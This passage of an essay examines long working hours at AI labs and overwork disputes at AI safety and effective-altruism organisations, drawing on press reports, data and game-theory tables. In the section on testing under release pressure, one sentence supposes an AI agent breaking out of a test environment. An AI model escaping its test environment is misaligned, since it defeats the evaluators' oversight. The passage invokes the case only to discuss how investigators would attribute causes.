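Mint's *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (2025), a syndicated Wall Street Journal article, reports that top researchers and executives at Silicon Valley's biggest AI labs regularly work 80 to 100 hours a week, and that several top researchers compared their work to a war. Safety researchers at these companies may end up working similar hours whether or not they accept the argument for sprinting.

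### What employees told reporters

Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, told the Wall Street Journal, "We're basically trying to speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years" (PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*). That would be ten times the usual pace. A 100-hour week is only two and a half times as long as a 40-hour one, so most of the speedup would have to come from other sources, such as more staff, more computing power or AI itself.

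Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the BBC in August 2026 about development pushes that could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026). A technical employee who left OpenAI in 2025 had worked at least 70 hours most weeks, and described "crisis meetings", weekend work and harsh performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs. This person now works 50 to 60 hours a week at another AI startup, except during release sprints. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC's requests for comment.

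Working 90 hours over seven days means almost 13 hours every day, which makes a full night's sleep unlikely. In Pencavel's munition records, output stopped rising at about 63 hours a week, so the records give a company no reason to expect more output from 90 hours than from 63.

It is hard to know how typical such weeks are. The BBC's sources for these figures were anonymous, and employees with terrible schedules have more reason to talk to a reporter. The 90-hour figure is for peak periods, and the Journal's is for people at the top. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) concludes that overwork on this scale appears limited to a small group of sought-after experts, some of whom earn seven figures.

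Payroll data would not show how long people work, because a fixed salary is the same after 40 hours as after 90. Badge records would show when people were in the building, but would miss work at home and count dinner at the office as work. Some of Reid's consultants passed for 80-hour workers while working 50 or 60, which is a reason to be careful with what people say about their hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo models and wrote the Interconnects essay on burnout, thinks plenty of the social media talk about working hours is showing off, but that enough of it is real.

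In February 2025, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told employees working on its Gemini models that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity, and recommended coming to the office at least every weekday (Fortune (2025)). Munition workers' output peaked at close to that many hours, though at 60 hours an extra hour added only about a fifth as much output as an ordinary one.

### 996 and the sixth day

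Some startups advertise their hours. Orosz (2025), in *The Pulse #142*, a newsletter for software engineers, reports that the coding company Cognition expects at least 80 hours a week. Its chief executive, Scott Wu, wrote that many of its people "literally live where we work". Job descriptions at another startup, Lovable, promised long hours and asked for people who thrive under urgency, "with AGI timelines approaching", though the company's reasons for hurrying were presumably commercial.

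Orosz attributes the hours partly to a belief, which he doesn't share, that the first company to build AGI will leave its rivals no chance. He also points to money, arguing that most people would refuse to work 80-hour weeks indefinitely for ordinary pay but would accept one to three years of them for $10 million. Few researchers at safety nonprofits will ever get that offer, so the hours at startups are a poor guide to what safety work requires.

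He also doubts that long hours guarantee success. Cognition's main product was among the least mentioned AI tools in his 2025 survey, and Icon, an advertising startup that demanded seven-day weeks, seemed to be turning into an ordinary agency. Two companies are weak evidence, but stories about the Macintosh team leave out cases like these.

The 996 schedule was common at Chinese technology companies until 2021, when China banned it, at least on paper. Orosz says Europe outlaws such hours too. But Fortune reports that American companies adopted intense schedules partly to compete with China.

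Restaurant purchases provide some measured evidence of a sixth working day. In Ramp's *Our data shows San Francisco tech workers are working Saturdays* (2025), the company's economist, Ara Kharazian, compared when employees of San Francisco businesses used Ramp corporate cards for restaurant meals, deliveries and takeout in January to August 2025 with the same months of 2024. The share of purchases made between noon and midnight on Saturday was larger in 2025. He had seen no such rise in earlier years, and the rise in New York was about a quarter as large.

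Kharazian concludes that 996 is real, but the data can't show that anyone works 72 hours a week. The rise also appeared outside the software industry, though Ramp's customers tend to be keen on technology. Quartz reports that he links the culture to companies calling staff back to the office. Someone who used to work at home on Saturdays and now works in the office, with a team lunch, would add to the rise without working more hours.

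### How rivals cancel each other's hours

A company gains from longer hours only if its rivals don't copy them. Suppose two equally matched companies are each 24 months from some dangerous milestone at 50 hours a week. On the munition curve, going to 60 hours raises output by about 11%. If progress rises in proportion, the possible results are these:

| Hours at company A | Hours at company B | A reaches the milestone after | B reaches it after |
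|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 24 months | 24 months |
| 60 | 50 | 21.6 months | 24 months |
| 60 | 60 | 21.6 months | 21.6 months |

Each company does better by working 60 hours a week, whatever the other does. When both do, neither has a lead, their staff are more tired, and the milestone arrives 2.4 months sooner. The real effect is probably smaller, because progress also depends on computing power. If only half of progress depends on labor, the milestone arrives only a little over a month sooner.

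If the safety teams also go from 50 hours a week to 60, they get 11% more done each month but have 10% fewer months, so by the milestone they have done about as much as they would have at the old pace. People outside the companies, including academics, legislators and the staff of AISI, also lose the 2.4 months, with no increase in monthly output to make up for it.

This makes overtime feel more necessary to a safety researcher, since her colleagues' long hours have already shortened the time she has for her work. She is right that she would fall further behind if she alone stopped working overtime. But the safety staff's extra effort only makes up for the time lost to everyone's longer hours. That is one reason to prefer a limit that applies to every company, whether on working hours or, as Amodei proposes, on the pace of development.

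In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*, Lambert calls competition an underrated driver of progress in language models, and users get better products sooner. But faster progress is a problem for anyone who thinks safety research needs more time. The other guest, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about building language models, describes the companies as constantly leapfrogging each other. If so, a lead of 2.4 months may not last long enough to make the work worthwhile for the people who did it.

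### AI tools and the longer day

AI companies have suggested that their tools will give people more free time. According to *AI skulle ge mer fritid* (Andersen, 2026), a Google engineering director predicted in 2020 that AI would bring a four-day week by 2025. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI encouraged companies to try a four-day week without cutting pay. The former employee who spoke to the BBC said OpenAI hadn't tried one itself while they worked there.

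Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan, of the Haas School of Business at the University of California, Berkeley, found the opposite at an American technology company with about 200 employees. They observed work on site two days a week for eight months, from April to December 2025 (Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*). Ye attended meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews, asking people to describe their work and what had changed since they began using AI.

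In an interview with Laura Counts, Ye described three changes. People took on tasks that others used to do, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent instructions to AI tools at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, which filled the pauses in their day. They also worked on several jobs at once, such as reviewing code while an AI system ran in the background. Often nobody had asked them to do this. They enjoyed the momentum while working, but some felt busier and more stretched when they looked back. In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recognised the pattern from his own work and called the productivity boost "exhausting".

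Ye and Ranganathan's account of this unfinished research gives no measured hours and covers one company, which isn't a frontier lab. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) measures work patterns at a single firm, using timestamps from when software developers wrote or reviewed code. After they adopted AI, the time between a developer's first and last recorded action of the day grew by about 40 minutes. The share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%, and weekend work rose from 0.3 to 0.6 days a month. These modest changes overstate the extra hours, because a developer who produces more code leaves more timestamps.

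Forty minutes a day is less than three and a half hours over five days, so if AI tools have a similar effect at the frontier companies, they explain very little of a 90-hour week. The effect could be larger there, since employees can leave AI agents running for hours. Anthropic has said Claude can work alone for seven hours on some tasks, so an engineer who starts one at ten in the evening may be tempted to check on it at five in the morning. Neil Thompson, a researcher at MIT, suggested that people also spend the time AI saves on putting changes in place and making sure they work (Allwork.Space's *AI Promised A Four-Day Workweek. Tech Workers Say They’re Working 90-Hour Weeks* (2026)).

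### People who want to do it

PYMNTS reports that many of the workers interviewed felt worn down and missed their families and friends, yet repeatedly said the hours were their own choice. Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the Journal that everyone was working all the time without "any kind of natural stopping point", but also that she didn't want to leave good ideas unexplored.

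Raschka said on the podcast that he had developed back and neck problems from working without enough breaks, which nobody had forced him to do. He had worked that way because he found the work exciting. Lambert replied that the same was true at OpenAI and Anthropic: "They want to do this work." Lambert rowed for Cornell as a student, and in his essay he compares training language models to elite sport and calls the comparison with war out of touch. He writes that people who love a sport can train 20 hours a week alongside a full-time degree and find it easy. But athletes also understand the value of rest, he adds, and without it the mind may fade faster than the body.

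A researcher who loves the work and recovers well may be giving up less than an outsider thinks, which is a good reason not to assume that a 70-hour week must be exploitation. But Lambert also writes that the best researchers feel they have to keep going or fall behind. The choice therefore depends partly on what everyone else does, and someone who loves her work could still prefer to go home at seven if her rivals did too.

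Lambert also said that his friends who are professors seemed happier on average than his friends at frontier labs, and that people were "definitely burning out". Neither he nor Raschka works at one of the leading companies, so both are partly describing other people's experiences.

To show how far the sense of urgency can go, Lambert cited a joke in San Francisco that the last six months of 2025 were the final chance to build anything of lasting value in AI, and that everyone who missed it would join a "permanent underclass". Anyone who took the joke seriously would have had good reason to give up sleep, but only until the end of the year. Lambert doesn't expect everyone to reach AGI and then stop working, and he calls AI progress a "long-haul".

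### Lilian Weng's departure

In July 2026, Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, the startup she had co-founded with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She wrote that she had been ill more often in the past seven months than at any other time in her life, and cited "consistent stress and workload" (The Next Web). According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), she also said she wanted a more focused position. Within days, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones.

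Weng was describing her own experience as a co-founder, and she knows best why she left. Her note isn't evidence about hours at OpenAI. Her reported return suggests that changing roles can matter as much as leaving the industry. A founder has to manage people and money as well as research, and may find it harder to delegate.

Press reports have grouped her with other people who stepped back in 2026. *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家 and based on a Business Insider article, mentions Fidji Simo of OpenAI and Greg Yang, a co-founder of xAI, who both moved to advisory roles because of illness. Simo has a chronic condition that affects the heart rate, and Yang has Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks. Neither case shows that work caused the illness. Three prominent departures also can't show how often people leave for their health, because the press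 doesn't report on engineers who quit quietly.

### Safety staff on a release schedule

Reports of long hours aren't enough to conclude that a company tested its models less carefully, because a tired team may still finish every test. The length of the testing period also matters, and even a well-rested team may not get enough time. A tester who works 40 hours a week for three weeks has 120 hours with a model. If managers cut the period to one week, she loses a quarter of that time even if she works 90 hours. Longer hours also can't speed up some checks, since an AI agent may need days to finish a long task and a surprising result needs a second run.

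To find out whether haste has weakened a company's tests, an outsider would need to know how many days the testers had with the final version of the model, which planned tests they dropped, and whether managers refused requests for more time. If an AI agent breaks out of a test environment, investigators can't conclude that haste was the cause just because the engineers who built it had been working late for months. They would have to find a step that someone rushed or skipped, or a mistake they could reasonably trace to fatigue, as the contractor's investigators did after shuttle operators drained the liquid oxygen in 1986.

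Amin Shali, who left Google in May 2026, told the BBC that the AI race had contributed to failing systems, though he did not link it to safety tests. He said the company had moved processors and memory to AI projects, which disrupted other teams. Engineers often had to work through the night to fix the problems, and he said his sleep and health had improved since he left. Google declined to comment.

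Safety staff may have little say over the pace. Meta workers told the BBC that managers had "drafted" people into AI teams, and a former employee said that anyone who refused had to quit, though the company has reportedly softened its approach. Experienced researchers may have more power because, as Axios points out, the leading companies hire from the same small pool. If their employer expects 90-hour weeks, they can probably find another that wants their skills. New graduates have less bargaining power and may also be more afraid of a bad review.

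A safety team that agrees to a release sprint can ask for something in return. The most useful concession may be a minimum testing period that managers can't shorten when the team works faster, because otherwise the overtime may only bring the launch forward. Ye also recommends a short pause before major decisions, in which someone has to give a counterargument. The pause would take a few minutes of a 90-hour week, and the people making the decision may be too tired to think of a counterargument unless someone is assigned to.

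## Overwork disputes at AI safety and effective altruism organizations

A researcher who leaves an AI company because she is tired of its release schedule may find it just as hard to refuse extra work at a nonprofit that shares her worries about AI, even though the nonprofit has no product to launch. Her colleagues there believe that lives depend on the work, and they may also be her friends, housemates or future funders. Former staff and outside critics have publicly accused several such organisations of treating people badly. Some of these complaints mentioned overwork, but it was seldom the main issue.

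### Redwood Research

In March 2023, anonymous critics posted a review of Redwood Research on the Effective Altruism Forum. Most of it concerned research and funding. The part about Redwood's culture drew on conversations with current and former staff and people who had spent time in its office. The critics alleged a high rate of burnout and said managers had fired, sometimes with little warning, people whose work suffered after something bad happened in their lives. One person had spent four months on a work trial without knowing whether a job would follow.

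The critics also wrote that some of Redwood's leaders did not think rapid turnover and burnout were significant problems. They didn't name the leaders, but the view resembles the comment Shlegeris made the year before, when he was Redwood's chief technology officer. He was writing about the field as a whole, so his comment doesn't show how Redwood treated its staff. Redwood privately disputed a related claim that its leaders did not see work culture as pressing.

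Working hours were only part of this complaint. The critics gave no figure for weekly hours and said they did not object to long hours or intense work in general. They thought Redwood gave staff too little support, and that even on short timelines it made no sense for staff to burn out in under a year. They conceded that management might be only partly to blame, because Redwood recruited people who already expected AI to arrive soon and go badly.

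Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, replied that he shared many of the concerns. He thought the organisation's worst mistake had been to grow too quickly, which strained inexperienced managers and gave some people "an unexpectedly bad experience". Karnofsky, who sat on Redwood's board, and Cotra had warned him about this several times. Thomas's reply did not address the firings. One former employee wrote that the allegations matched their awful experience. Another had learned from an automated email that their short contract was over, but attributed this to poor communication after talking to Shlegeris.

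Thomas admitted that Redwood grew too fast and managed people poorly as a result. The burnout rate is unknown because nobody has published a count.

A commenter in *Critiques of Redwood Research* asked what the critics wanted instead. He argued that it is easy to say people work too intensely, but that it is a different and more complicated claim that Redwood would get more done in the long run if everyone worked ten fewer hours a week. As a rough estimate from the munition records, going from 60 hours to 50 lowers output by about 10%, which for ten researchers is one person's work for a year. The shorter week would make up for that if it prevented two six-month absences a year. Redwood's managers could have checked whether they were losing that much work to absences.

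### Nonlinear

The best-known dispute involved Nonlinear, a small organisation that supported AI safety projects, and had little to do with working hours. Nonlinear's founders travelled from country to country, and some of their staff lived with them in rented houses. Ben Pace, who had managed a shared office for people in the field, spent 100 to 200 hours looking into complaints from two former employees, whom he called Alice and Chloe. He published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* in September 2023.

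Alice and Chloe received about $1,000 a month, with most of their living and travel costs paid. Chloe told Pace that she had wanted a proper salary so she could decide where to live and what to eat. Alice had €700 left when she quit, not enough for that month's bills, though within a week Nonlinear paid her about €2,900 that it owed her. Both women said the founders discouraged them from spending time with "low value people", including their families, and that they feared retaliation if they spoke about what had happened.

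According to Alice, one founder praised her almost daily, once saying, "You're working more than 99% because you care more than 99%". When the founder wanted a quick decision, she wrote to Alice that people were working on saving the world and that their disagreements must not hold those people back.

The two employees also said they did all the household chores because their time was worth less to the organisation. This reasoning puts no limit on their hours, because it ignores their need for rest and their right to refuse. If a founder's hour is worth $200 and an assistant's $20, it is always efficient for the assistant to wash the dishes, even if she has already worked fourteen hours that day.

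Nonlinear said it disputed 85 of Pace's claims. In December its founders published a long reply, *Nonlinear's Evidence*, which said the complaints came mostly from two of 21 employees, who wanted more money and felt isolated and persecuted. It also said one of them had accused most of her previous employers of abuse. Pace had counted about seven staff, most of them remote interns. By that count, the two who complained, Alice and Chloe, were the only employees who had worked with the founders in person, whereas two complaints from 21 people would suggest that most staff found the organisation tolerable.

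Pace wrote that several people, and in some respects the founders, confirmed the low pay, the isolation and the lack of a proper legal structure. Other claims still rest on conflicting accounts. For example, Alice said nobody would fetch her vegan food when she was ill with COVID-19, but the founders said they had bought her vegan burgers.

The investigation was controversial. Pace said he had searched for negative information, and he promised each of the two women $5,000 for their time and courage. *Nonlinear (org)* (2023), LessWrong's index of posts about the dispute, includes an essay by another user criticizing the investigation, mainly because Pace published without waiting for evidence the founders had asked for time to collect. Becker (2023), in *Why include Drew?*, noted that the process could also have left out negative information, since Pace had reason to omit stories with weaker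 evidence.

### Leverage Research, MIRI and CFAR

Leverage Research, founded in 2011, studied psychology and social change and had close early ties to effective altruism. In October 2021 a former member, Zoe Curzi, published an account of her last years there, before the original group broke up in 2019. She complained mainly of psychological control, describing supervisors who examined their subordinates' minds in long sessions while also having power over their work and social lives, and said the experience left her with symptoms of trauma. Leverage's founder responded with a letter of sympathy, and the organisation later released the results of an inquiry, which recorded both good and bad experiences.

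Curzi's account prompted Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) from 2015 to 2017, to write about her time there and around the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she said she had kept quiet largely because she was afraid. She described secrecy, a belief that AI was close, and a fear that discussing the wrong idea could help bring about a catastrophe. She thought this atmosphere had contributed to her severe mental health crisis in 2017. Like Curzi, she did not complain mainly about long hours.

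A leader of MIRI said he believed she was truthfully reporting what she remembered. He said he hesitated to say more in case it discouraged others from criticising a former employer. In the comments, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander instead attributed much of the harm to the influence of someone outside both organisations. That person disputed this, and Alexander later added that they were still trying to work out what had happened.

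Taylor noted in her reply, *Occupational Infohazards*, that her first post had fallen from above 200 points to 61 since Alexander's comment, which had 382. Many readers evidently found him persuasive, but that doesn't establish what made someone ill.

Other people who had worked there disagreed about what it was like. An anonymous commenter said that CFAR's staff spent most of their time with one another, looked down on "normies" and thought outsiders lacked the reasoning tools to save the world. A person who had worked at CFAR and then MIRI for six years said that his friendships outside the community had grown stronger in that time, but that this did not make Taylor's account false, because people there lived very different lives. Another commenter guessed that an ordinary American would be at least ten times more horrified by life on Leverage's psychology team in 2018 and 2019 than by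 life at MIRI or CFAR.

Taylor's former employer did not deny her account of her own experience, so her distress is well established. No inquiry has compared her account with her colleagues' experiences, so the cause of her distress remains unestablished.

### Alameda and FTX

Hours were extreme at Alameda Research, the trading firm Sam Bankman-Fried started in 2017, and at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that followed. Neither was a safety organisation, but Bankman-Fried and many of the early staff were effective altruists who planned to give away most of what they earned. At his fraud trial in 2023 he testified that he worked 12 hours on slow days and as many as 22 on busy ones, with a day off every couple of months. The judge later found that he had lied on the stand about other matters, so his testimony is weak evidence even of his own hours. In his book about Bankman-Fried, Michael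 Lewis reports a complaint from Alameda's first months that Bankman-Fried expected everyone to work 18-hour days.

About half the staff left in the spring of 2018. One co-founder later said that she and others had quit partly over risk management and business ethics. Long hours may have made the place unpleasant, but these were more serious reasons to leave.

The evidence on stimulants is also more limited than the company's reputation suggests. Bankman-Fried's lawyers told the court that he took Adderall, an amphetamine, on prescription for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and struggled to concentrate at the trial without it. Caroline Ellison, who later ran Alameda, had written on Twitter in 2021 about the pleasures of regular amphetamine use. These statements don't show how many employees took stimulants or whether they took them to work longer.

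The jury convicted Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars from customers. Nobody established that tiredness or drugs led anyone to commit fraud, but Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried thought rules against lying and stealing did not fit with his aim of doing the greatest good. Someone who reasons this way about customers' money is also unlikely to respect colleagues' time off.

### The AI Security Institute

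In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that several staff at Britain's AI Security Institute were on sick leave because of stress. According to a summary in the Russian daily Kommersant (2026), people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed tight schedules for testing unreleased models and worry about how quickly AI was improving and spreading. SBS News adds that some staff were receiving counselling, and that a former researcher at the institute said colleagues constantly asked whether anything could stop what was happening. Neither summary includes a reply from the institute.

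The two causes call for different remedies. If the schedule is the problem, the institute could hire more testers or insist on receiving models earlier. But an extra week with a model may not help a tester who fears that it will do great harm. An employee at Google DeepMind similarly told the newspaper that people were leaving or taking sick leave partly because they felt they were losing control and building something harmful.

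It is hard to tell how unusual the situation is. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, published in the Indian Express in May, put the institute's staff at roughly 100. In Britain's official surveys, two or three in every hundred workers say each year that their job has caused or worsened stress, depression or anxiety. "Several" people in a hundred could be close to that rate or well above it, though only some of the surveyed workers will have taken sick leave. The Indian Express also reports that the institute released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, which is fast, but the testers may have had access before the announcement.

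No figure for working hours is public, but this case suggests that people can suffer from such work even when they don't depend on their employer for a home or a social life. A former employee told the Financial Times that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can make the culture very stressful, and sometimes toxic. Staff there are civil servants with regular pay and sick leave, so they could stop for a while when the strain became too much, whereas Alice had only €700 to fall back on.

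### Agreeing to long hours

Pace wrote that adults can agree to things that later hurt them, and that he was wary of protecting people from their own choices. This seems right for long hours too. A person who loves her research and has savings can reasonably choose to work 65 hours a week. Her agreement means less if she didn't know what the job involved, can't refuse a particular demand, or can't change her mind later.

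Chloe's case shows the first problem. She applied to be an assistant, and says she learned only after flying out that the job involved driving. She then drove without a licence for a month or two. Applicants for research jobs may find it just as hard to learn what hours to expect. On a recruitment page, the AI Security Institute promises "mission-driven" colleagues and enough support to "ship quickly". An applicant can't tell from either phrase whether she will work 40 hours a week or 60. Startups that advertise 80-hour weeks are at least open about their hours. An applicant can ask how many hours the team worked before its last deadline, and how many people left in the past year.

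The mission makes it harder to refuse a demand to work more. An employee at an ordinary firm can decide that the firm's profits aren't worth working on a Sunday. A safety researcher usually believes in the goal as strongly as her manager does, and the manager may be sincere in appealing to it. She can accept that AI might kill everyone and still doubt that doing this task on a Sunday would change that. But she has to argue this to someone who may write her next reference, in a field with few employers. Taylor said that people around MIRI justified what they did as "helping MIRI", a justification that makes it hard for an employee to ask whether helping MIRI is the right aim.

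A worker's freedom to stop working long hours depends partly on the law. British employers can't require anyone to average more than 48 hours a week unless the worker agrees in writing. The worker can later cancel that agreement with at most three months' notice, and the employer may not punish them for doing so. American federal law sets no such limit for most salaried professionals. A California nonprofit could voluntarily adopt the British rule, at least for people who join during a sprint and later want to stop.

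An employer can also make it easier to quit by keeping work separate from housing and friendships. If a researcher's manager is also her landlord, or her closest friends all work on her team, she may lose her home or her friends as well as her salary if she quits. Some people enjoy living with their colleagues, and a shared house can save travel time. But the employer should not hold the lease, and the researcher should have enough money of her own to leave.

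### Long hours without a dispute

Long hours alone do not seem to cause these disputes. The commenter Ben had worked 50 to 70 hours a week for about ten years and described no grievance. Many employees at AI companies report longer weeks and still say they want to be there, although high pay gives them another reason to stay.

| Case | Working hours | Dependence outside the job | Public complaint |
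|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | Barely mentioned | Shared housing, travel, little cash | Isolation, pay, fear of retaliation |
| Redwood | Intense, no figure | Friends, funders and employers overlapped | Burnout, sudden firings |
| AI Security Institute | Tight test schedules, no figure | None alleged | Stress and low morale |
| Ben | 50 to 70 a week | Unknown | None |
| Los Alamos | Six days and many evenings | Army housing on a closed site | Little about hours |

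The Nonlinear and Ben cases fit the idea that dependence matters more than hours. Los Alamos fits it less well. Its scientists lived in housing the army controlled and needed permission to travel, yet many remembered it as the best time of their lives. They also had their families with them, had Sundays off, and could see their work progressing. A closed site and a grave mission are therefore not enough to make people miserable. The scientists' success may partly explain their fond memories, and wartime secrecy would have kept most complaints from reaching the public.

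Employees' silence is poor evidence that they are content. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and some feared losing shares they had already earned if they refused. People with little money may keep quiet because they need a reference. Some workplaces with no public dispute may therefore be the ones where employees risk the most by speaking out.

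These disputes are also more visible than most because rationalists and effective altruists write long posts about their own institutions and argue in public about details that another industry would leave to lawyers. A reader who has seen thousands of comments about Nonlinear, but nothing comparable about a law firm or a university laboratory, may conclude that the field treats people unusually badly.

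Surveys could help, but the available data is limited. In one survey of about 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how this compared with other industries, a comparison needed to interpret the figures. Burned-out people may also have been more likely to respond.

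Organisations could publish how many staff leave or take stress leave each year, including those who never complain. In a team of 15, one departure changes the annual rate by almost seven percentage points, and readers may easily work out who left. Funders could instead collect the numbers from all the groups they support and release only the totals.
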